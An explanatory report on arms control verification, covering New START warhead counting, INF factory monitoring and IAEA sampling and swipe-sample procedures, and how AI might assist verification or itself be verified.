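# Arms control verification and whether AI systems can support it

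## What verification must establish and where AI enters

Arms control is an agreement between states to limit weapons. A government may promise to keep no more than a set number of long-range missiles, or to use its uranium only for electricity. Verification is how other governments find out whether it keeps the promise. The methods developed mainly in the nuclear field. From the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted limits on each other's arsenals but had little reason to trust each other's claims, so they developed ways to check them independently.

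Artificial intelligence raises two further questions. The first is whether software can do part of the checking. The second is whether anyone could check the software itself well enough for states that distrust each other to accept its output as evidence. The second question applies especially to the models that researchers and governments use to forecast wars or warn of an attack.

### Monitoring, verification and the judgement of compliance

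Monitoring means collecting information about what a party is doing. Verification means using that information, under agreed procedures, to judge whether the party is keeping a commitment. The two are easy to confuse because the same satellite can serve both. The United States would photograph Russian missile fields even without a treaty, but it can use the photographs for verification only once a treaty sets how many missiles Russia may have.

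*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a guide written for the US Congress, splits the process into five parts. The treaty text sets out what the parties may have and do. Monitoring gathers data. Analysts then sort the data, judge its reliability and combine it into a picture of the other side's forces. Political leaders judge whether that picture shows a violation. If they decide it does, they try to resolve the matter by asking the other side to explain or correct its conduct.

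The two main forms of monitoring are national technical means and on-site inspection. National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. On-site inspections are visits by foreign or international inspectors, and they take place only where an agreement provides for them and sets rules of access. Some inspections are routine, while others follow a suspected violation. Inspectors usually check what they find against a declaration, which is the party's own statement of what it holds and where.

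Data may do little to settle a dispute over compliance, as a case from the 1980s shows. The United States detected a large early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, allowed such radars only on the periphery of a country's territory, facing outward, and this one stood in the interior. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and offered a definition of "periphery" that would have included the site. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, doubt that the radar mattered militarily, since it was unsuitable for directing a missile defence. The United States pursued the case anyway. The violation raised fair questions about Soviet conduct under other agreements,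 and the accusation also helped the Reagan administration against critics of its own missile defence programme. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation.

No court or agency had the authority to rule on the radar. Under the US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties, each state analyzes the evidence and reaches its own verdict, and the two sides can argue about their findings in a standing commission. An AI output can enter this process as monitoring data or as part of the analysis. Political leaders still decide the verdict, and they can dismiss good evidence or press a weak case.

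No verification regime catches every violation. Negotiators have aimed to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, a standard that leaves rivals considerable room to disagree about how much doubt is acceptable. The strength of a particular check is measured by its detection probability, the chance that a check of a given size finds a violation of a given size. A miss is a real violation that the check fails to flag, and a false alarm is a flag raised when there is no violation. Both terms also apply to systems that warn of attacks, with an attack in place of the violation.

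### Checks inside a state and checks between states

Panda and McKeon (2026), who both come from the nuclear field, argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that nuclear verification has two major forms with different purposes. Writers on AI governance often borrow from it as if it were one thing.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which are checks that a state's civilian nuclear material stays civilian. They are meant to detect in time if a state diverts enough material to matter for a weapon. Under its standard agreements, the agency must verify that a state's declarations are both correct and complete (IAEA, 2013). Declarations are correct if the declared material is where the accounts place it, and complete if there is no undeclared nuclear activity elsewhere. Completeness is much harder to establish because inspectors have no list of undeclared activities to check.

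States that are party to an arms control agreement, such as a ceiling on missiles or a ban on nuclear tests, use verification to decide whether the behaviour they observe complies with it. Panda and McKeon stress that verification has no general form. The checks under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 were extremely intrusive, while the nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring system works entirely at a distance.

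"Intra-state", their word for safeguards, could mislead, because IAEA inspectors are outsiders and the governments most interested in their findings may well be rivals of the inspected state. In practice, safeguards differ from arms control between Washington and Moscow in what inspectors examine and in who draws the conclusions. The agency draws them for safeguards, whereas Washington and Moscow each drew their own. Coverage also differs. In China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the agency works under voluntary agreements and, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports, its conclusions concern material in selected facilities. They do not cover those countries' weapons.

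Verifying limits on AI is a different problem depending on who is inspected. A government that polices how its own companies use computing power is doing something like safeguards. Two governments that accept a common ceiling on their military AI would need something closer to treaty verification, because each would be inspecting an adversary. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification have been political, though the available technology has limited it too, and they expect the same of AI verification.

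### Counting, sampling and repeating

Much of the evidence comes from simple operations, whoever judges it. Inspectors count weapons. Under New START, the last US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear forces, they compared the number at a base with the number the other side had declared. Inspectors also sample. When a store holds too many items to measure, IAEA inspectors test a random selection. Measurements are also repeated, with a second party using an agreed method on the same object to see whether it gets the same result.

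All of this depends on four conditions. There is a declared baseline to compare findings against. There is a physical object that stays where it is, or at least remains the same object, while people argue about it. The parties have agreed on a standard, including what counts as one missile. The other side can check the result, either by going back to the object or by examining the instrument. Examining the instrument for this purpose is called authentication, and it means confirming that the instrument reports what it measures and that nobody has altered it to mislead. A radiation detector supplied by the host is of little use to a visitor who cannot authenticate it.

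### AI as an instrument and AI as an object

In arms control verification, AI can be either a tool for checking compliance or the thing being checked. For example, if a camera watches a store of spent nuclear fuel for three months, a program can pick out the few minutes in which a container moved, so an inspector does not have to watch the rest of the footage. The AI is a tool in this case because the commitment being verified is about the fuel.

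AI can itself be the object of verification. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a scheme for verifying military systems. States would first agree on what to open to inspection, including the models' code, training data and logs, with privacy protections so that no country has to hand over everything. They could begin with computing power, which leaves a measurable footprint, and track how much of it each country uses for military AI, roughly as inspectors track nuclear material. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* examines what the IAEA's nuclear verification mechanisms could offer a future system of AI verification.

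The same AI system can be both a tool for verification and something that must itself be verified. If the state that owns a fuel store suspects that the camera software reports movements that never happened, or the inspectors suspect that it was trained to miss real ones, somebody must authenticate the software before either side can rely on its flags.

That is harder with AI than with the camera. A trained model is a program whose behaviour nobody wrote out as rules. Its developers start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, run the program on many examples, and gradually adjust the weights until the outputs come close to the ones they want. The finished weights determine the model's output for a given input, but an inspector cannot tell what the model will do by reading them. One natural test is to rerun the same model on the same input, or have another party do so,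 and compare the outputs.

The most relevant models here are warning models, which are statistical or AI models that estimate whether violence or an attack is coming or under way. The term covers both civil-war forecasting and missile-attack warning, which are very different. Researchers who forecast civil wars give a model conflict-event records, which are compiled mostly from reports and each give the date and location of one violent or political event. The model might then estimate the chance of serious fighting in a country over the coming months. Missile-attack warning uses satellite and radar signals that may or may not be launches, and officers have minutes to decide. A bad civil-war forecast may lead to aid or diplomats being sent to the wrong place, while a false missile alarm could lead a government to fire its own missiles.

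Neither kind fits well with counting, sampling or repeating a measurement, because no party declares in advance what violence it will commit, and two inspectors cannot visit next month's fighting. The hard part of the comparison is whether anything else can replace a declared baseline and an object to inspect.

Access to the model would not be enough, because its inputs can be wrong. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, describes how a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of US-Israeli strikes. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. According to a Military Times investigation cited in the paper, the likely cause was that the Maven Smart System, an AI-driven intelligence platform that the Pentagon uses, had relied on an outdated record that still classified the site as a military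 compound. If so, an inspector could have examined every weight in the system without finding the error.

### The state of the treaties in late 2026

Verification is less common in arms control agreements than the famous treaties suggest. Wan, Tefera and colleagues used a database maintained by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. The highest is verified compliance, where a body with rights of access can confirm what states report. The next is demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks. The third is consultation, where states can raise concerns but there is no binding mechanism. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight at all.

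The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with verified compliance, the 2000s none, and the 2010s two, one of which was New START. Wan, Tefera and colleagues define this top category by an independent body such as the IAEA, but they include New START, under which the two parties inspected each other, so the category seems to be wider than its description. Stricter coding would probably change the totals but seems unlikely to remove so steep a drop. The counts cover only new agreements, and inspections continue under some older ones, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention.

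A companion analysis, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range forces, scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scored 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, with many exceptions. The analysis attributes the highest scores less to the danger of the weapons than to the presence of two rivals with equal reason and ability to demand checks. Both studies came out of a two-day research event, and the second depends on weightings that its team chose, so the scores are only rough. They also describe provisions on paper. New START ranks second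 even though Russia announced well before the treaty's end that it would no longer take part in its verification and consultation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023).

None of the three top scorers is still in force. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits US and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its numerical limits for another year. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a press report that US envoys and Russian officials had informally agreed to stay within the limits for six months while talks began. Neither arrangement included inspections or agreed definitions, and Lewis argues that without them each side can do more or less what it likes. He gives the example of Russia's Oreshnik missile, which Moscow can classify as intercontinental or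 intermediate-range as it suits. American submarines could also go to sea with more warheads without Russia knowing.

By August, when the six months from February ended, Washington had shown no interest in Moscow's proposal to keep the treaty's key provisions and wanted a "better" agreement that included China, and the two governments were not talking, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

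On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. One possible opening was that Xi Jinping's statement left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the summit might bring a detailed look at the subject closer, but he saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would start, either with Washington alone or among the three, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

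## Counting declared weapons

New START has lapsed, but its rules are still the best example of how one nuclear power can count another's weapons. They are specific, down to the two rolls of adhesive tape a visiting team could bring. Much of the detail is meant to stop the host from changing what it has declared before anyone can check it.

### From a national total to one missile

The treaty limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A deployed missile is, roughly, one that sits in its silo, submarine or mobile launcher. Satellite images show silos and submarines well enough to count them fairly accurately, but they don't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Verifying the warhead limit therefore required the most cooperation from the other side.

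Counting under New START began with declarations that the United States and Russia each made twice a year. Each government declared its total of deployed warheads, the separate totals for land-based and submarine-based missiles, and the number at each missile or submarine base open to inspection. The United States used Russia's declarations as its baseline for judging Russian warhead numbers, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025).

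Every missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the owner applied the number with its own technology and could not change it afterwards. Inspectors could check the number against the declared list, which made it hard to show them the same missile at two bases. An unlisted number would suggest an undeclared missile. The scheme relied on honest labelling, since inspectors would have no reason to suspect an undeclared missile with a copied number unless they found it away from the location listed for that number.

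Between declarations, each side had to keep the list current by notifying the other when a missile moved to another site or went in or out of deployment. When a submarine entered long maintenance, for example, its crew unloaded the missiles, and their warheads no longer counted. By May 2012, fifteen months after the treaty took effect, the two sides had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

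Each side could make 18 inspections a year to check the other's declarations. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases for deployed missiles, submarines and bombers, and eight were Type Two, at places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges. Each side made all 18 in 2011. The department's table *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* shows that by October of the second treaty year, the United States had made nine Type One and five Type Two inspections, and Russia had made seven and five.

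For a Type One inspection, the team flew to an agreed point of entry and had up to four hours after landing to name the base it wanted to visit. The host then had an hour to restrict activity at the base. Once the restrictions began, nobody could remove missiles or closed vehicles large enough to hold one, open a closed silo door, or start work to add or remove warheads. When the team reached the base, the host declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile to inspect. The host therefore had to give a count for every missile without knowing which one the inspectors would choose.

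Even then, the inspectors did not see a bare warhead. The host could prepare the missile's front section out of their sight and cover each reentry vehicle, the cone-shaped shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. To make sure nobody removed a warhead during this preparation, the inspectors could look over the room beforehand, watch or seal its exits, and check it again afterwards. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered shapes from no more than five metres away.

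The treaty counted every reentry vehicle on a deployed missile as one warhead, so nobody had to measure what was inside. If the host declared another object on the front section non-nuclear, it had to convince the inspectors, and it could use a neutron detector to do so. In the standard procedure, the escorts first measured the average background radiation, B, at least 50 metres from the missile. The object passed as non-nuclear if its reading was no higher than B + 4√B, which is 140 counts for a background of 100. Random counts typically vary by about √B, so background radiation alone would almost never push a non-nuclear object over the threshold.

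### What a correct count leaves out

A count can follow the rules exactly and still misrepresent the arsenal. New START counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever it carried. If a country had 50 deployed heavy bombers that could each carry 16 nuclear weapons, they would add 50 to the official total whether they were carrying 800 weapons or none.

START I, the earlier treaty, could instead overcount warheads. It limited them indirectly by assigning a number of warheads to each launcher, so a count of launchers gave an upper limit rather than the actual number, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. The gap became large as the United States took warheads off its missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* compares a START I count of more than 5,900 American warheads with a real number below 2,200.

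Satellites could do much of the launcher counting, but New START's more accurate count of missile warheads required inspectors on the base to look under the nose cone. Neither total included warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many. A confirmed count is good evidence that a state has kept to the agreed rule, but it is not enough to establish how many nuclear weapons the state could use.

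### Watching the factory gate

The INF Treaty allowed no ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides inspected each other's bases, and each kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories to watch what came out.

The Americans chose to monitor the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, near the Urals, which had made the banned SS-20 missile. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* reports that thirty inspectors lived beside the plant for thirteen years. They could patrol the perimeter, install monitoring equipment, watch the exits continuously and inspect railcars as they left, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. The plant kept making the SS-25, a similar missile that was permitted. Inspectors elsewhere used a neutron measurement to tell it apart from the SS-20.

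The Soviet Union chose to monitor Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. Its inspectors were due to start in early July 1988 but waited until 5 July out of respect for Independence Day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. They checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Monitoring at both plants ended on 31 May 2001, when the INF Treaty's inspection rights expired, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

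An inspection at a base checks the declared list on one day. Monitoring at the gate of a missile factory also checks what could be added to the list, because any new missile from that factory has to pass the inspectors. To avoid them, a state would need another factory or a hidden stockpile.

START I also had monitors at the Votkinsk missile plant, but New START did not. The Bush administration had agreed to end the arrangement, and Russia then refused American requests to restore it. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that the United States could watch by satellite. The Union of Concerned Scientists considered this enough, together with identifiers and inspections at bases, to reveal any militarily significant breach. The Heritage Foundation's paper *New START* disagrees and treats the end of gate monitoring as one of several serious losses from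 START I. The 48-hour rule does seem weaker than permanent monitoring against deliberate cheating, because Russia could move a missile out without announcing it, and the United States would not know when to look.

### How much ten inspections can catch

Suppose a base has 50 missiles, and 5 of them carry more warheads than their owner declares. An inspection of one missile chosen at random has a 10% chance of finding one of the five, and so a 90% chance of missing them. The chance that ten independent inspections all miss them is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one inspection finds one is about 65%.

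This result rests on several assumptions:

- The inspectors choose at random from all 50 missiles each time, so they may pick the same one twice. If they never repeated a choice, the chance would rise to 69%.
- The same five missiles stay overloaded through all ten inspections, and the host cannot unload them between the announcement of a visit and the inspectors' choice.
- An inspector who looks at an overloaded missile always notices the extra warhead.

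Ten inspections at one base would also have used up a side's whole yearly allowance of Type One visits, which had to cover every missile, submarine and bomber base in the other country. The 65% figure still holds for visits spread across missile and submarine bases if one missile in ten is overloaded at each base, but not if all the cheating is at a base that nobody visits.

Random inspections are most likely to miss small violations, which usually matter least. Ten inspections would have a 35% chance of missing all five missiles that carry an extra warhead, but those missiles add only five warheads to a limit of 1,550. If 15 of the 50 missiles were overloaded, ten inspections would have a 97% chance of finding at least one.

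The inspections may also have discouraged cheating. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the negotiations, told senators that each side knew the other could uncover discrepancies between reports and reality, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. Warner was defending the treaty, but his argument is sound, because a government that falsified its figures would run a real risk of foreign officers finding more warheads on one of its missiles than it had just declared.

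### Undeclared sites and disputed definitions

A count can match the declaration every time and still miss a missile in an undeclared warehouse, because neither the count nor the declaration includes that missile. Evidence of such a missile has to come from outside the count, for example from a satellite image, an informant or the discovery of a missile whose identifier is not on the declared list.

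Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons while international inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied the nuclear record partly to see whether states could count AI chips similarly. The older safeguards system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker found no known major failure in the stronger systems, including those of the INF Treaty, START I and New START. This is encouraging, although undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. New START dropped the inspections of suspect sites that START I had provided for.

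Two countries may both know about a weapon but disagree about whether it fits a treaty's definition and should be counted. The United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile called the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) says the United States gave Russia the internal Russian designator for the mobile launcher's chassis, the names of companies involved in developing and producing the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. Russia acknowledged the missile but denied that its range reached 500 kilometres. Counting the missiles could not have settled whether all of them violated the treaty, as the United States claimed, or none did, as Russia claimed. The treaty's inspections had also ended in 2001. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

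### When inspections stop

Refused access is the easiest failure for inspectors to notice, but it is much harder for them to know whether the host has anything to hide.

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States and Russia still exchanged data and notifications, and in early 2022 both remained in compliance, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The pause left each side with less evidence about the other's weapons, but neither had to treat the pause as a sign of cheating.

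That changed in August 2022, when the United States wanted to resume inspections and Russia barred them at its facilities. *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022) reports that Moscow complained the American terms did not reflect "existing realities". Russia then called off a November meeting of the commission in which the two sides discussed such problems. On 31 January 2023 the United States for the first time accused Russia of violating the treaty, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). It accused Russia of refusing inspections but did not allege that Russia had too many warheads.

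On 28 February Russia notified Washington that it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States, which considered the suspension legally invalid, stopped sharing its own data in March and its notifications in June. It also stopped facilitating Russian inspections on its territory (U.S. State Department, 2023).

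By 2024, the United States could rely only on its own intelligence. The U.S. State Department could not certify that Russia had complied that year. It had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but it thought Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times.

Without inspections and declarations, American intelligence could still rule out a large violation but not a small one. The department conceded that restoring inspections and declarations would still have left some uncertainty about the exact number. It put further details in a classified annex, so other governments could not check how it had reached its estimate. It also judged that Russia's violations did not threaten US national security.

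## Choosing and testing samples

New START fixed the number of inspections, and the chance of catching a violation followed from that number. IAEA inspectors instead choose the probability they want of catching a diversion of a given size, then calculate how many items they must measure to reach it.

### How many items to measure

The IAEA measures diversion against the significant quantity, which its glossary of safeguards terms defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture, so they are not the smallest mass that can sustain a chain reaction.

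The inspectors also need a target for the detection probability, commonly 90%, 50% or 20%. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, assigns 90% to plutonium and highly enriched uranium, 50% to low enriched and natural uranium, and 20% to checks on the seals of that less sensitive material. The targets differ partly because some materials take less time to turn into a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, but would need three to twelve months if it started from low enriched uranium.

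The number of measurements, n, then comes from a short formula:

n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

Here N is the number of items in the store, β is the accepted chance of a miss, and r is the number of items the state would have to falsify to obtain a significant quantity. If inspectors choose n of the N items at random, they miss any one falsified item with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that they miss all r is about (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula, and the inspectors round the result up.

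Suppose a store has 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state that wants 8 kg can empty four of them and leave dummies in their place, so r is 4. For a 90% probability of finding at least one dummy, β is 0.1, and 0.1^(1/4) is about 0.56. The inspectors must therefore measure about 44% of the containers, or 88. A 50% probability requires 32 measurements, and a 20% probability requires 11.

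The formula is an approximation. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* compares it with the exact calculation, which assumes that no item is measured twice. For the plutonium store, the exact answer is 87. The approximation overestimates the number of measurements needed, because each dummy that escapes measurement takes up one of the unmeasured places, leaving fewer for the next.

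The number of measurements needed can also be very small. Geist gives the example of a power reactor with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. A state would have to remove 15 assemblies to obtain 75 kg, and five measurements are enough for a 50% probability of detection. The inspectors also count all 100 assemblies, since they can detect a missing one without an instrument.

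### Emptied containers and small losses

A state could also take a little plutonium from many containers. If it removed 0.2 kg from each of 40, it would again have 8 kg, but now one container in five would be short. The formula gives 12 measurements instead of 88. But each of the 40 would still hold 1.8 kg and would pass a simple radiation check.

The IAEA sorts falsified items by how much is missing, because each kind calls for a different instrument:

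- A gross defect means that all or most of the declared material is gone. A yes-or-no test for radiation can find it.
- A partial defect means that some of the material is missing and some is still there. Inspectors have to measure the quantity, and Geist gives agreement with the declaration to within about 10% as the usual test.
- A bias defect means that only a small fraction is missing. Finding it takes destructive analysis, in which a laboratory uses up a small sample of the material to measure it to better than 1%.

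The table shows four ways to take 8 kg from the same store, with the measurements needed for a 90% detection probability.

| Removed from each container | Containers affected | Measurements needed | Loss the instrument must detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 4 | 88 | 100% |
| 1 kg | 8 | 51 | 50% |
| 0.2 kg | 40 | 12 | 10% |
| 0.04 kg | 200 | 1 | 2% |

In the last case every container is short, so any container the inspectors pick will be short, but they can still fail to notice the shortage.

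The IAEA therefore distinguishes between the chance of selecting a falsified item and the chance of recognising it as falsified. The detection probability depends on both, so an unsuitable instrument can lower it substantially. Suppose an instrument's readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 5%, and inspectors flag only shortfalls of more than 15% to keep false alarms rare. They would flag a container that is 10% short only about 16% of the time, and twelve measurements would catch the diversion about 32% of the time instead of 90%. With a scatter of 1% and a threshold of 3%, they would flag almost every short container they measured, and the detection probability would remain about 90%.

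Inspectors do not know which method a cheating state would choose, so they divide the sample among instruments. In Geist's example, a store holds 200 items with about 5 kg of uranium-235 in each, and the detection probability is 50%. The formula gives ten measurements, and the IAEA's software assigns six to a gross-defect test, three to a partial-defect test and one to destructive analysis. Few precise measurements are needed because a state that takes only a little from each item has to falsify many items, which makes a small sample more likely to include one.

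### A closed list

Both N and r come from the physical inventory listing that the state sends the IAEA. The listing gives the identification and quantity of each batch of nuclear material. Inspectors check that the listed items are there and draw their sample from the listing.

The 90% applies only to what is on the list, as with New START's counts. The inspectors cannot extend it to containers in an undeclared building because they don't know how many there are and have no chance of selecting one. Krawec proposes a similar list for AI, covering all the hardware in a data centre, but rates its feasibility as low because no international body could compel developers to supply one.

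The list must also give accurate quantities. The formula assumes that all items in a group hold the same amount. Jaech and Donoho (1989) call this assumption generally invalid to some extent in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*. More recently, *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models the obvious way to exploit the assumption, emptying as few items as possible.

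The effect can be large. Suppose the 200 plutonium containers still average 2 kg, but 20 of them hold 4 kg each and the rest about 1.8 kg. A state could get its 8 kg by emptying two of the heavy ones. The 88 measurements that gave a 90% detection probability would now give 69%.

The remedy is to sample the heavy containers as a separate group. That takes 14 measurements among the 20 heavy containers and 67 among the other 180, or 81 in all, which is fewer than before. IAEA inspectors already sort items into groups with similar properties, called strata, before they sample. Separate sampling works only if the declared weights are roughly right, or if the inspectors weigh the containers themselves.

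### Why the inspector must choose at random

The formula also depends on every item having the same chance of selection, whatever the host does. If the host knows which 88 containers the inspectors will measure, it can empty four of the other 112, and the detection probability falls to zero.

A fixed pattern can be nearly as bad, even when the host knows only part of it. Suppose inspectors measure every fifth container on the list, 40 in all, and choose the starting point at random. Each container then has a 20% chance of selection. But if the host empties four containers spaced five places apart on the list, the inspectors will find either all four or none, so they have only a 20% chance of catching the diversion. Choosing all 40 containers at random would raise that chance to 59%.

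The timing of inspections also matters, because a state missing material from one facility could borrow some from another during an inspection, and the inspectors would count the same material twice. The IAEA can respond by inspecting both facilities at once or within a short time of each other.

Inspectors can also arrive at short notice on a random date. To support these inspections, the operators of some fuel plants send daily details of receipts, stocks and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox. The operators therefore commit to their figures before they know whether anyone will check them, much as a host country under New START declared the number of warheads on every missile before inspectors picked one.

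Random inspection also saves effort, and the IAEA wants to do more of it. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) names better randomisation as one of the keys to inspecting effectively within the agency's existing resources. The agency still wants outside help to develop tools for planning random inspections and drawing random samples of items, according to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026).

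### Following a swipe sample

Measuring containers tests whether the declared material is where it should be. Inspectors look for undeclared activities by searching for the tiny particles that work with uranium or plutonium leaves on equipment and walls. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can analyse single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. These swipe samples can help detect such work in the undeclared building if inspectors can get to it or to something that has been inside it.

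The analysis is so sensitive that a speck of dust from the wrong place could be mistaken for evidence of a secret enrichment plant, and most of the sampling procedure is meant to prevent such contamination. The IAEA's laboratory prepares the sampling kits in a clean room. The IAEA says each kit contains two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cotton swipes and zip-lock bags. Inspectors open the sealed swipes only at the spot they are sampling.

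At least two people take the samples, including a collector who handles the cloth and an assistant who normally does not touch it. Before they go in, they swipe their own hands and clothing. This pre-inspection check sample records what they may have brought with them.

The team takes several swipes from neighbouring patches of the same surface. It cannot divide a wall as it would a powder, so these replicate swipes serve as a split sample. Different laboratories can analyse different cloths, or the agency can keep one in reserve. The cloths are not perfect duplicates, because a rare particle may stick to one and not to the next.

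Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* describes what happens to the cloths next. Each goes into its own plastic bag, and all the bags go into a larger one with the paperwork. They then travel to the IAEA's laboratories by hand delivery or secure transport. The laboratories screen the cloths for radioactivity, replace their identities with a code, and distribute them between the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria and, at the time Wagman wrote, 16 others around the world. Because of the code, an analyst who wanted to help or harm a particular country would not know which cloths came from it.

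Some laboratories dissolve the whole cloth and measure the average composition of the uranium on it. Others analyze individual particles. A few particles of highly enriched uranium in a lot of natural uranium dust would hardly change the average, but particle analysis could find them. Analysts at the agency then compare the results with the state's declarations about the site.

Inspectors can seal containers or monitor the room with a camera so that nobody can tamper unnoticed with items awaiting measurement or present the same item twice. Inspectors must also authenticate the seals and camera to make sure they can be trusted.

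### More than one laboratory

According to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, written when the network had 25 laboratories, the IAEA's own laboratory could analyze no more than 20% of the environmental samples. The number of samples collected had doubled in a decade, from about 300 to 600 a year.

By mid-2025 the network had 26 qualified laboratories, located at the European Commission and in 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. This mix of countries probably makes the results harder to dismiss, since a government that distrusts an American laboratory may find it awkward to reject a matching result from a Russian or Chinese one.

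The IAEA checks the laboratories with regular comparison exercises that cover the main analytical techniques. Several laboratories analyse equivalent material, and one whose results differ from the rest has to find out why. Quality control is still a concern, and in January 2026 the IAEA included quality assurance across the network, especially for particle analysis, among the 17 priorities that most needed outside support. The list also included more capacity for environmental samples.

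The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample its inspectors send away. A laboratory earns and keeps its designation by taking proficiency tests, in which it must identify the relevant chemicals in samples of unknown content.

A laboratory knows when it is taking a proficiency test and may take more care than usual, so blind controls are a better check on routine work. The organiser puts a clean cloth and one with a known uranium content among the real samples, all under similar codes. If the laboratory reports uranium on the clean cloth, contamination or an error occurred after the organiser prepared it. If it misses the uranium on the other, its negative results on the real samples are less reliable.

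Agreement among separate laboratories supports their analysis, but it does not rule out contamination during collection. If an inspector's sleeve contaminates a surface before anyone swipes it, every laboratory may correctly find the same particles. The team checks for this by also sampling its own hands and clothing.

### How failures show in the data

Contamination often leaves a pattern. If unusual particles found on the wall were also on the inspectors' clothing before they entered, the team probably brought them in. If the particles appear on one cloth but not on its neighbours, they may have come from handling in the laboratory, or they may really be rare. The agency can settle some of these cases by analysing a reserve cloth or swiping the surface again.

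Instrument error is harder to interpret because it can be random or systematic. Random errors go in both directions and largely cancel out over many measurements, but systematic errors all go in the same direction, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce them. In the store of 200 containers, which holds 400 kg of plutonium, a random error of 2% per container makes the total uncertain by only about 0.6 kg. A systematic error of 2% shifts the total by 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

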